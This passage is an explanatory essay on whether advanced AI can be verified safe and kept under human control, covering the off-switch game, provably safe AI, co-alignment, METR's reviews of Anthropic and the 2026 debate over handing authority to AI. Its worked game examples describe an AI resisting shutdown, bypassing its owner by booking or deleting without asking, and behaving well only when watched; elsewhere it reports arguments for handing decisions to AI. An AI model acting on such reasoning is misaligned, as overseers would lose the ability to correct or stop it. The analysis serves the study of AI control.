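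Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claimed a further limit, that no fixed verifier can certify all safe cases above a certain complexity. His theorem shows only that a verifier cannot prove both that a case is safe and that its complexity exceeds some large number. The verifier may still be able to prove that the case is safe, just as the proof about the pump works for every request, however long and random the number in it. His recommendation that each action come with its own proof of safety does not depend on the broader claim.

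### Yampolskiy's case that control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, who considers doom almost certain, argues more broadly that people cannot control advanced AI. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he accepted that engineers can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses, but he was concerned with the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He argued that people can make such a system safer but never completely safe, and that nothing less is enough when the danger is extinction.

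*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down a later version of Yampolskiy's argument into premises. Permanent control would require a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Developers would have to write the most complex software ever made without a single bug, then keep it bug-free for a hundred years or more while it changed itself and malicious people interfered with it. The system could also store parts of its code elsewhere, where no proof about the original would cover them.

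The comparison with perpetual motion is weak, because the laws of physics forbid perpetual motion, but no known law forbids a particular program from staying safe for a century. Also, not every bug makes a program unsafe. An insulin pump could have a hundred bugs in its display and still never exceed its dose limit if a separate, verified component controlled the dose.

His point about self-modification is much stronger, because each change is another chance to make a mistake. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) expresses this mathematically. Suppose a safety gate examines every change that a system proposes to itself, and let δₙ be the chance that the gate would accept the *n*th change if it were harmful. For the risk to stay bounded, the sum

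δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + …

must be finite, however many changes the system proposes. A constant error rate keeps adding up, as a constant yearly risk does, but if the rate starts at 0.1% and halves with every change, the sum never exceeds 0.2%. The gate must also keep accepting enough good changes for the system to go on improving. The paper proves that this is possible under some conditions and impossible under others, which is more informative than a general verdict that control is impossible.

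*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that using a more capable AI to supervise the first one would not avoid the problem, because somebody would then have to verify the supervisor. That is true if the aim is an infallible check on any possible system, but a simple supervisor that enforced one narrow rule would be much easier to verify than the AI it supervised.

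Yampolskiy also argued that people cannot have both control and safety. He imagined a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because exercise would be good for them. Explicit control is dangerous because the car obeys even an unsafe order, while delegated control may be safe but leaves the passenger with no control.

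The example describes a real conflict, but it leaves out final control. A passenger who could cancel the trip to the gym and take the wheel would still have final control, even though the car had chosen the destination. A superintelligence might be able to prevent such an override, but the example does not show whether it would.

Yampolskiy's publisher summarised his position in an announcement called *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, warning that nobody should develop AI without such a proof. But the lack of a proof that control is possible does not prove that it is impossible. In 2020 Yampolskiy found that people on both sides of the question mostly offered opinions. Demanding a proof would be unreasonable for a program that recommends films, but it is much more reasonable for a superintelligence that rewrites itself, because nobody could repair the damage if people lost control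 permanently.

### Requiring the AI to supply a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed running a powerful AI program only if it comes with a proof that it meets requirements written by humans. AI could write both the program and the proof, but people would keep control of the requirements and of the software that checks the proof.

People could rely on such a proof even if they didn't trust the AI that wrote it. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy, and a checker for one widely used system has only 300 lines of code. A sound checker would reject a proof of a false theorem even if a superintelligence could persuade a human reviewer to accept it.

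Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to build such checks into hardware. A DNA synthesiser would not make a sequence, and a computer chip would not run a program, without the required proof. They would begin with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, partly because an AI might persuade, bribe or blackmail the people in charge. People would exercise control mainly by setting the conditions in advance. The scheme is compatible with Zeng's rule for nuclear weapons if a launch needs both a person's approval and a proof that the conditions have been met.

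The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path" to controllable AI at or above human level. The paper argues that a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of safety exists, some sequence of events must make it unsafe, and a powerful AI might find that sequence. This is correct in principle for a fully described computer. But a proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to find, so a system without a known proof may be safe. The argument also covers only the computer, not the people who use it.

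### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro later joined Bengio and 14 others in turning the idea into a general framework. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described three components, which an insulin pump can illustrate:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For the pump, it would describe how insulin changes a patient's blood sugar.
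- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for example that blood sugar must not fall below a certain level.
- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct. If certainty is out of reach, the verifier can instead prove that the chance of failure is below some limit.

Allowing a limit on the probability partly answers Yampolskiy, because society could decide how much risk to accept instead of demanding perfection.

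Dalrymple and colleagues argued that testing alone cannot provide this kind of guarantee. OpenAI and outside experts tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A researcher writing in Scientific American made a more basic objection. A model that always told people the truth and one that did so only until it gained power over them would both pass every test run before the second model gained that power.

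A proof could distinguish between those two models because it covers situations that have not happened yet. But it would have to cover a very large neural network, and Tegmark and Omohundro thought such networks were too messy inside. They hoped that AI could extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that people could verify. Their plan therefore depends on replacing the neural networks that all the leading AI systems use.

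### What a proof can miss

The pump could still kill someone even though the proof about it is correct. A patient could request ten doses in a row, or 10 units could be too much for a small child. In both cases the programmer proved the wrong thing. Or a pharmacist could load insulin five times as concentrated as the program assumes, so that 10 units on the screen meant 50 in the body. In that case the model of the world would be wrong, even if the specification were perfect.

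Specifying "harm to people" in general is far harder. Dalrymple and colleagues admitted that harm is a vague term with disputed cases. A surgeon cuts a patient open to help them, and a new factory may create jobs in one town by destroying them in another. Manipulation is especially hard to define because a model can mislead someone using only true statements.

Instead of harm, developers could specify something easier to measure, such as hospital admissions. But an AI told to keep admissions low could succeed by persuading sick people to stay at home. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. A more capable AI would find more of these loopholes, so the specification needs to be most accurate for the most powerful systems.

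Dalrymple and colleagues gave a simple formula for errors in the world model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system that someone has proved safe according to that model will stay safe for *n* steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^*n*

If the error rate is one in a million per step, the guaranteed chance of staying safe falls to about 37% after a million steps. An AI that acted once a second would take that many steps in less than 12 days. The true chance could be much higher, since not every error in the model leads to harm, but the proof would not show this.

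They had two main replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. The first was that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them openly. Stating the assumptions is worthwhile, but it does not make them true. The second was that an AI dangerous enough to threaten humanity would have to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. But nobody might be able to inspect the AI's model. The AI would also need only one plan that worked, while a safety guarantee would have to cover every plan it might try.

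Narrow guarantees avoid most of these problems. An engineer does not need a theory of human welfare to specify that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. Programmers have proved that seL4, a small operating system core, is correct, though it took enormous effort. But attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

Even so, narrow guarantees could do a lot to prevent extinction. Provably secure locks on laboratories and weapons could deny an AI some of the physical control that RAND lists as a requirement for causing extinction, without anyone having to define harm.

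Pérez-Acle's results suggest how to write requirements that a machine can confirm. "Publishes a signed attestation before acting" is easier to confirm than "never does harm", because one finite record is enough to show that the program did it. A record could also show that a person had approved an action, but a machine could confirm only that somebody had signed, not that they had understood what they were signing.

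### Bengio's AI without goals

Bengio has proposed removing the AI's goals rather than proving that they are safe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes his "Scientist AI", a system that would help people understand the world without pursuing aims of its own. It could assist researchers and act as a guardrail by assessing an AI agent's proposed actions before the agent takes them.

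Dalrymple and colleagues described a related method, favoured by Bengio, in which an AI considers many theories that fit the evidence instead of relying on one. Suppose an agent plans to release a new chemical into a river. Theories with a combined probability of 90% predict no harm, while the remaining 10% predict a 50% chance of poisoning a town. The total risk is 5%, so with a limit of 1% the guardrail would block the release, whereas a system that relied only on the most likely theory would allow it.

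If the system really had no goals, it would have no reason to deceive people or resist being switched off. But a user could easily turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would most likely achieve some aim and then taking that action. Its predictions could also affect events, since a forecast that a bank will fail can make customers withdraw their money. If used as a guardrail, it would still need a definition of harm, though it could account for uncertainty about that definition.

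Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea, and in January 2026 he said the work had made him much more optimistic about a technical solution. A guardrail would have to judge the actions of agents that may be more capable than it is, and companies would have to accept the delay and lost business when it blocked an action.

### What AI's mathematical proofs change

Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would soon transform the search for proofs. The best system they cited could prove 82.6% of the theorems in a standard collection that people had already proved. By late 2026, AI was proving famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle, including the quantum conjecture proved by Physical Superintelligence's system. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, has verified some of these results.

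This removes one of the main practical objections to their plan. Verifying software used to take so much expert work that few organisations attempted it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, expects that AI coding agents could reduce this work enough to make verification practical for many parts of the infrastructure that AI runs on, though it does not expect this to eliminate every risk. Better provers would also let a cautious gatekeeper accept more programs. For example, if an AI proved Goldbach's conjecture, the gatekeeper could safely run the program that searches for exceptions. Turing's result would still hold, so there would always be other safe programs that the gatekeeper could not verify.

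AI has helped much less with stating the right theorem. Suppose a programmer asks for software that sorts a list of names, along with a proof that the result is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and Lean would accept the proof, because the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same names as the input. Mathematicians have usually agreed on the exact statement of a famous conjecture years before AI proves it, but there is no agreed statement of what it would mean for an AI to leave people safe and in control.

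AI can help people write better requirements. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested using it to criticise a specification and to produce cases where two versions would give different results. For example, it might show the pump's designer that ten doses in an hour satisfy the rule. The designer would still have to set the limit. They could spend weeks on that decision and ask doctors who had never used the AI, whereas someone reviewing 1,000 machine decisions a day has less than half a minute for each.

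## Would an AI let people switch it off?

Engineers can prove properties of a particular program, but nobody has proved that a superintelligence would obey people. If someone built one without such a proof, human control would depend partly on whether it had any reason to let people stop it. Zeng told the Security Council in 2023 that nobody had given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect humankind. Some years earlier, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, had worked out one reason an AI might accept human control.

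Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep intelligent machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Some people think this will always work, because a machine has no survival instinct unless somebody programs one in. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine would have a reason to resist being switched off even without such an instinct, since it can rarely achieve any goal once it is off. Stuart Russell of Berkeley gave the example of a robot told to fetch coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

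### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled the problem as a game between a person and a machine. Suppose an AI assistant has found a cheap, non-refundable holiday for its owner but does not know whether she would want it. It can do one of three things:

- act, by booking the holiday without giving her a chance to stop it;
- shut down, which abandons the plan;
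- defer, by showing her the plan and letting her either approve it or switch the AI off.

Let *U* be the value of the plan to the owner, positive if the holiday would make her better off and negative if it would make her worse off. Shutting down is worth 0. The AI's only aim is to do what is best for her, but it is unsure what *U* is.

Acting is worth E[*U*], the average of the possible values of *U*, weighted by how likely the AI thinks each one is. If the owner never makes mistakes, she approves the plan when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Deferring to her is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where max(*U*, 0) means whichever is larger, *U* or 0. This is never smaller than *U* and never smaller than 0, so the same is true of the averages:

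E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Deferring to a faultless person is therefore never worse than acting or shutting down, and it is better whenever the AI is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that the holiday is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Its options are worth:

- acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- shutting down: 0
- deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

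The AI does better by deferring to its owner because her decision gives it information. If she switches it off, it learns that its plan was bad for her, and its goal is to avoid such plans. A random power cut from lightning would give it no such information, so the AI would have good reason to protect itself against lightning but not against her.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

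0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−20) × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

Deferring is still better than shutting down as long as *e* is below about 0.43, so an AI this unsure of its plan would defer even to someone who was wrong 40% of the time.

The more confident the AI is in its plan, the lower *e* must be for it to defer. If it thinks the plan has a 90% chance of being good, acting is worth 7 and deferring is worth 9 − 11*e*, so it defers only while *e* is below 0.18. If the time lost by asking also subtracted one point, the limit would fall to 0.09. The table shows the limit at different levels of confidence, with no penalty for asking.

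| AI's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Error rate above which the AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

An AI that is certain of its plan's value has no reason to defer to a fallible human. If it knows that the plan is worth +10, acting gives 10, while deferring gives an average of 10 × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the chance that the human wrongly rejects the plan. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same result in a different version of the game.

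Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not think an AI should always defer. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not give the child an off switch, because the car already has the right goal and the child is a poor judge of whether the car is pursuing it. Few people would object to this, but a superintelligence might be further ahead of an adult than the adult is ahead of a toddler, and the same reasoning would then justify ignoring everyone.

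They also derived a formula for the case where the AI's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the AI's next best option is

σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*

Here *r* measures how sharply the person's chance of approving a plan rises as the plan gets better, and *c* is the chance that the person overrules the AI's best guess. The AI has a strong reason to defer when it is very unsure and the person judges plans well, but it may have no reason to defer when it is confident and the person often overrules it.

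For these calculations, they assumed that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments only partly support this, since people were more careful when paid but still made many mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) called such assumptions typically unrealistic and extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

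The pattern of errors can matter more than the number. Take the AI that is 90% confident, and let *m* be the share of bad plans the person wrongly approves and *s* the share of good plans the person wrongly stops. Deferring is worth

9 × (1 − *s*) − 2*m*

The AI would defer to an owner who approves nearly every plan but bypass one who protects herself from bad plans. Deferring to a careless owner, who approves every good plan and 80% of the bad ones, has a value of 7.4, so the AI lets her decide. Deferring to a cautious owner, who stops every bad plan and a quarter of the good ones, has a value of 6.75, so the AI books the holiday without asking.

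This changes if a bad plan would be a disaster. When a bad plan loses 1,000 instead of 20, acting is worth −91, while deferring to the cautious owner is still worth 6.75. The AI then has a strong reason to obey the kind of cautious reviewer people would want in charge of a chemical plant. But if the AI wrongly rules out a disaster, it will calculate that it should go ahead.

### Keeping the AI uncertain

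Developers could make an AI defer to people by keeping it permanently unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful. In their simulations, the AI was most valuable when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified, and extra doubt reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from. For example, an assistant that could not tell whether its owner liked holidays would have to ask her about every one, and she would soon replace it with a more decisive product.

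Justified doubt also tends to disappear as an AI learns. After booking fifty holidays, the assistant knows a lot about its owner's taste and learns very little from her next answer. If it still thinks she errs 2% of the time, it will stop asking once it is more than about 99% confident. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. It would be harmless if the AI were always right when confident, but an AI that had learned the wrong lesson from those fifty holidays would be just as confident, and its owner could no longer correct it.

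Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out another limitation. In the game, the person's decision is the AI's only source of information about *U*. If the AI could learn what she wanted in some other way, it might have a reason to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

### When the AI and the person know different things

The basic game assumes that the person knows how good the plan is. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that an AI can sometimes do best by not deferring, even to a perfectly rational person.

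To take an invented case, an AI wants to delete some files to free up space. Only the AI can see whether a copy exists, and only the owner knows whether she still needs the files. The AI can ask for permission but cannot explain its reasons. All four combinations are equally likely, and deleting the files has these values for her:

| | She no longer needs the files | She still needs the files |
|---|---|---|
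| A copy exists | +10 | +2 |
| No copy exists | +10 | −20 |

If the AI always asks, an owner who still needs the files will refuse, because the average of +2 and −20 is −9. Always asking is worth 5 on average. Deleting the files without asking whenever there is a copy, and asking only when there is none, is worth 5.5. The owner does better when the AI bypasses her half the time, even though she makes no reasoning errors and the AI's only goal is her benefit.

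Letting the AI explain would solve this problem, since it could tell her about the copy. But she would have to believe it, and the persuasion experiments give her good reason to be careful. A superintelligence would also know many things that nobody could check.

The philosopher Sven Neth gives two more reasons for doubt in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). An AI might not value learning what people want, and even if it did, it might still fail to learn their actual preferences. The argument for deferring relies on the AI maximising average value. Suppose it is 90% confident in the holiday and its owner errs 10% of the time. Deferring has the higher average value, 7.9 against 7, but acting has a 90% chance of producing the good holiday, against 81% for deferring. An AI that cared only about its chance of success would therefore act. The owner might also press the switch because she was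 tired or because someone had lied to her about the hotel, and an AI that suspected this would learn little about her preferences from her decision.

### An AI with aims of its own

All these versions of the game assume that the AI is trying to do what is good for the person. Zeng was worried about a superintelligence that is not. Suppose an AI cares only about a goal of its own, and a plan is certain to be worth +10 to that goal. If people would stop the plan 40% of the time, acting gives the AI 10 and deferring gives it 6 on average. Their decision contains no information the AI can use, so it would treat a person with an off switch like any other hazard to its plan.

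The off-switch game does not refute Zeng, because it gives a reason for obedience only to an AI that already wants to benefit people, and nobody knows how to make sure that a superintelligence would. But the game shows that an AI can accept being switched off without a separate instinct for obedience. It also shows that even a well-meaning AI will resist correction if it is overconfident.

### Zeng's alternative: co-alignment

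*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining human oversight with empathy built into the AI. People would keep the final decision, and automated tools would find and explain places where the AI's values differed from theirs. Developers would also give the AI a sense of self, the ability to infer what others think and feel, and concern for their interests. The AI would then avoid hurting people because it understood what being hurt meant, rather than because a rule forbade it.

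Zeng and colleagues compare shaping an AI's behaviour to bringing up a child, and they want developers to start while AI is still weak enough to control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared humanity's position under a superintelligence to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends on humans. Zeng and colleagues reply that people still have a chance to shape a superintelligence, whereas gorillas never had an effective way to shape human behaviour. They also hope to copy the way morality evolved in mammals, whose care for offspring gradually extended to mates, relatives and larger groups.

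Zeng and colleagues see "no reasonable logic" by which a superintelligence would keep to conventional human values. They expect it to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. Under co-alignment, people and machines would work out shared values together, and people would have to change as well, by adapting their laws and learning to respect the machines' privacy.

There is a good argument for letting values change. In 1750 many educated Europeans saw nothing wrong with slavery, and an AI built to preserve their values for ever would have been a disaster. Co-alignment also addresses where an AI's concern for people would come from, a question the off-switch game leaves open.

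However, Zeng and colleagues' reason for expecting a superintelligence to abandon human values also applies to empathy. A superintelligence that can revise everything its makers taught it can decide that empathy was a mistake. They answer that a system brought up with real empathy would keep it as it grew stronger, and this may be true of some people. But their evidence comes from early experiments with much simpler agents, which cannot show whether empathy would survive in a mind that redesigns itself.

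It would also be hard to tell whether co-alignment had worked. If people's values moved towards the machine's, they might have learned something, or a very persuasive system might have talked them into the change. People in a completely manipulated society would report that they and the superintelligence now agreed about everything, just as they would if co-alignment had succeeded. Zeng and colleagues want to keep human oversight partly because the ability to understand other minds can help an AI deceive people. But that oversight becomes less useful as the machine changes the overseers' own values.

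An empathetic superintelligence might still overrule people for their own good, just as loving parents stop a toddler from driving. Giving it a right to exist would worsen this conflict, because worry alone would no longer be enough reason to switch it off.

Geoffrey Hinton has suggested a similar approach, based on the bond between mother and child, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) explored it in a small simulation. A simulated "child" learned to care under the supervision of a "mother" who could interrupt its rewards. The researchers then gave the child a way to switch her off. They calculated that the child would be better off doing so once the reward for caring fell below about 82% of the reward for its own activities, and concluded that "the care function we construct does not protect the supervisor". A simulation this simple cannot predict what a superintelligence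 would do, but it illustrates how a fixed amount of care may be enough for a weak system but too little for one with far more to gain by ignoring people.

Zeng and colleagues admit that there would be "no guarantee" of harmony. They also expect the whole effort to fail if either side doesn't do its part. This makes co-alignment a reasonable research programme but a poor basis for building a superintelligence soon.

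### What is known about current systems

Nobody can test a superintelligence, but researchers can examine whether present-day AI could escape human control. According to the International AI Safety Report of 2026, an AI would need the capabilities to undermine control, a tendency to use them in that way, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. The report's experts judged that current systems showed early signs of these capabilities, but not at levels that would allow a loss of control. They disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was in the future.

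*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, repeated that judgement. It added that evidence was growing for every relevant capability, including persuasion, cyber attacks and the ability to obtain money and computing power. Evidence that a system has one of these abilities does not show that it could combine them all and hold out against people trying to stop it.

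The Safety Report appeared before July 2026, when OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarized its first assessment of that incident in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control more capable agents.

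The two assessments are compatible, because an AI can be capable enough to cause an incident but far too weak to stop people from ending it. After the July incident, though, people could no longer argue that misaligned goals appeared only in artificial tests, or that companies would not give a system with such goals an opportunity to act on them, so the case for safety had to rely more heavily on the limits of what AI could do.

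### METR's review of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, came to a similar view of one company's systems. In August 2026, Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from the kinds of misalignment it considered more likely. It rated the overall risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment as low. Its previous report had rated the risk as "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review by a security blogger.

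In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

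The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The veto would be a reason to distrust a glowing review, but Anthropic is unlikely to have used it to obtain criticism this severe.

The reason for a low rating affects how long it will last. Let *t* be the chance that a model attempts something catastrophic and *k* the chance that the attempt succeeds. The risk is

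*t* × *k*

If, for illustration, *t* is 5% and *k* is 0.1%, the risk is 0.005%. A later model capable enough to raise *k* to 10% would raise the risk a hundredfold, to 0.5%, even if its goals were no worse. Evidence that *t* was tiny could still apply to later models trained in the same way, but METR did not find that evidence strong. So people can rely on the off switch today mostly because AI could not stop them for long, and not because anyone has shown that AI would choose to defer.

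These capabilities are growing quickly. The Safety Report cited an estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would grow roughly elevenfold in two years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reported that the abilities AI needs for research on AI were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Tests also provide weaker evidence because models often suspect they are being tested, and a model may behave well only when it expects people to be watching.

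METR had much better access for another assessment that month, including extensive unpublished data from Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI might speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

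## The 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

METR thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because the models could not yet do very much. In the autumn of 2026, many people in the industry expected that to change soon, and company leaders began to argue in public about whether people should want to stay in charge of a machine that made better decisions than they did. Zeng's rule implies that people should want to stay in charge. Some of the people building the machines seemed to disagree, though the dispute quickly grew to include who had said what.

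### What Axios reported and what people said

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Her sources for this were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She combined their account with documents and public remarks, some of them years old.

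| Statement | Whose it was | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| People will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent AI | Some Anthropic employees | Unnamed people who knew of internal discussions |
| A better world would be a "utopia ruled by god in a box" | An old Anthropic slide | Documents from a lawsuit |
| "Life-critical, safety-critical cases" should go to AI | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | A newspaper interview in February 2026 |
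| People should not accept a "handover" of society to AI | Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief | His post on X, 22 November |
| People should have "agency over the future" | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | Public remarks in November |

The phrase about people giving up their free will came from the headline and from unnamed critics, who feared that handing over some decisions would eventually lead to that. Nobody in the table proposed it.

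Amodei replied on X the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that faster decisions do not justify giving up self-government. He also distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing over government "a terrible idea", but that his view of letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole program was "mixed". An Axios spokesperson told Newsweek that the outlet stood by its reporting.

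The report and the denial can both be accurate, because Amodei was speaking for himself and Mills's main claim was about some of Amodei's employees. Most of Amodei's earlier remarks also fit his distinction. He had said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. The hardest remark to reconcile with the distinction comes from a 2024 essay, in which he described an economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he offered this economy as one possibility, and added that the AI's choices could derive from human values.

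The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thought it reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found that the denial matched Amodei's other public statements. He doubted that the "god in a box" slide, which he dated to 2023, had gone through full corporate approval.

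The public record seems to favour Mowshowitz on Amodei, but it contains much less evidence about how common the view is among Amodei's staff. Williams cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, with even higher support inside the companies. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for about three weeks when she published the estimate, so it is probably an impression from conversations.

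Amodei also complained that some rival AI executives repeat slogans such as "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Altman had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" that month, so the two men hardly differ on the stated principle, and both sell systems that take over more work every year.

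### Ball's "silent consensus"

Mills's report combined two beliefs, that a handover will happen and that it should. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had distinguished between them a month earlier in a lecture at Harvard. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), a version of the lecture published as his own opinion rather than OpenAI's, Ball argued that much of the industry has accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people agree on this because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good.

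In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting a man who builds AI at one of the big companies. He told her that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome. But he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and it was better than what he feared most, that everyone might die. A moral argument against handover would not change his mind, because he already half agrees with it; he would need to see a workable alternative.

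Ball rejects the forfeiture of "human primacy" and cites the labour market as evidence that it is not inevitable. He said that if someone had described today's AI to believers in the consensus five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there now is. This is a fair criticism of their forecasting, but it shows only that displacement has been slower than they expected. Ball conceded that he might be wrong, and said that many basic principles of liberalism might have to go if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors. That is close to the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe.

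Mowshowitz, who also opposes a handover, thinks its opponents at the AI companies have no plan for avoiding one. Apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last. In *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that very strong forces would push towards a handover. He quotes a post about one of these forces by roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee. Whatever their original goals, roon wrote, organisations end up giving more of themselves to the machines, because those that do so succeed.

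### The argument for handing over

About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, most of them because a driver made a mistake. If self-driving cars would prevent 80% of these deaths, each year of insisting on human drivers would lead to 32,000 avoidable deaths. People who kept driving because they enjoy it or feel safer doing it would be putting strangers' lives at risk for that preference. Supporters of delegation, as Mills describes their case, conclude that once the evidence shows a machine is safer, people should drive far less, if at all.

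The same reasoning applies beyond cars. If software chose the right dose more often than doctors, a hospital that let doctors overrule it would harm some of its patients. People also tend to overlook the harm that human decisions do, because they are used to it. Human governments have started wars and caused famines, and a superintelligence that prevented one of them would have saved more people than any car. Someone who wants humans to keep control of government must be willing to say how many deaths they would accept to keep it.

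The argument also fits how people already delegate decisions to others who will make them better. Passengers let the pilot decide how to land, and many democracies let a central bank set interest rates without asking parliament. The essayist Scott Alexander takes this furthest. In Teslo's reading, he would prefer to let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, provided people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned.

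Teslo questions whether anyone could ever establish that. Her doubt does not refute the moral argument, but it shifts the dispute to what "demonstrably" means. Everyone understands what it would mean to demonstrate that a car is safe.

### How far the comparison with driving goes

Driving provides an enormous number of trials. Suppose a company wants to show that its system fails less often than some rate *p*. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when

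*n* ≈ 3 / *p*

so a clean record of that length is good evidence that the true rate is lower. Human drivers in America cause very roughly one death per 100 million miles. A fleet would therefore need about 300 million miles without a death, which 10,000 cars driving 30,000 miles each would cover in a year.

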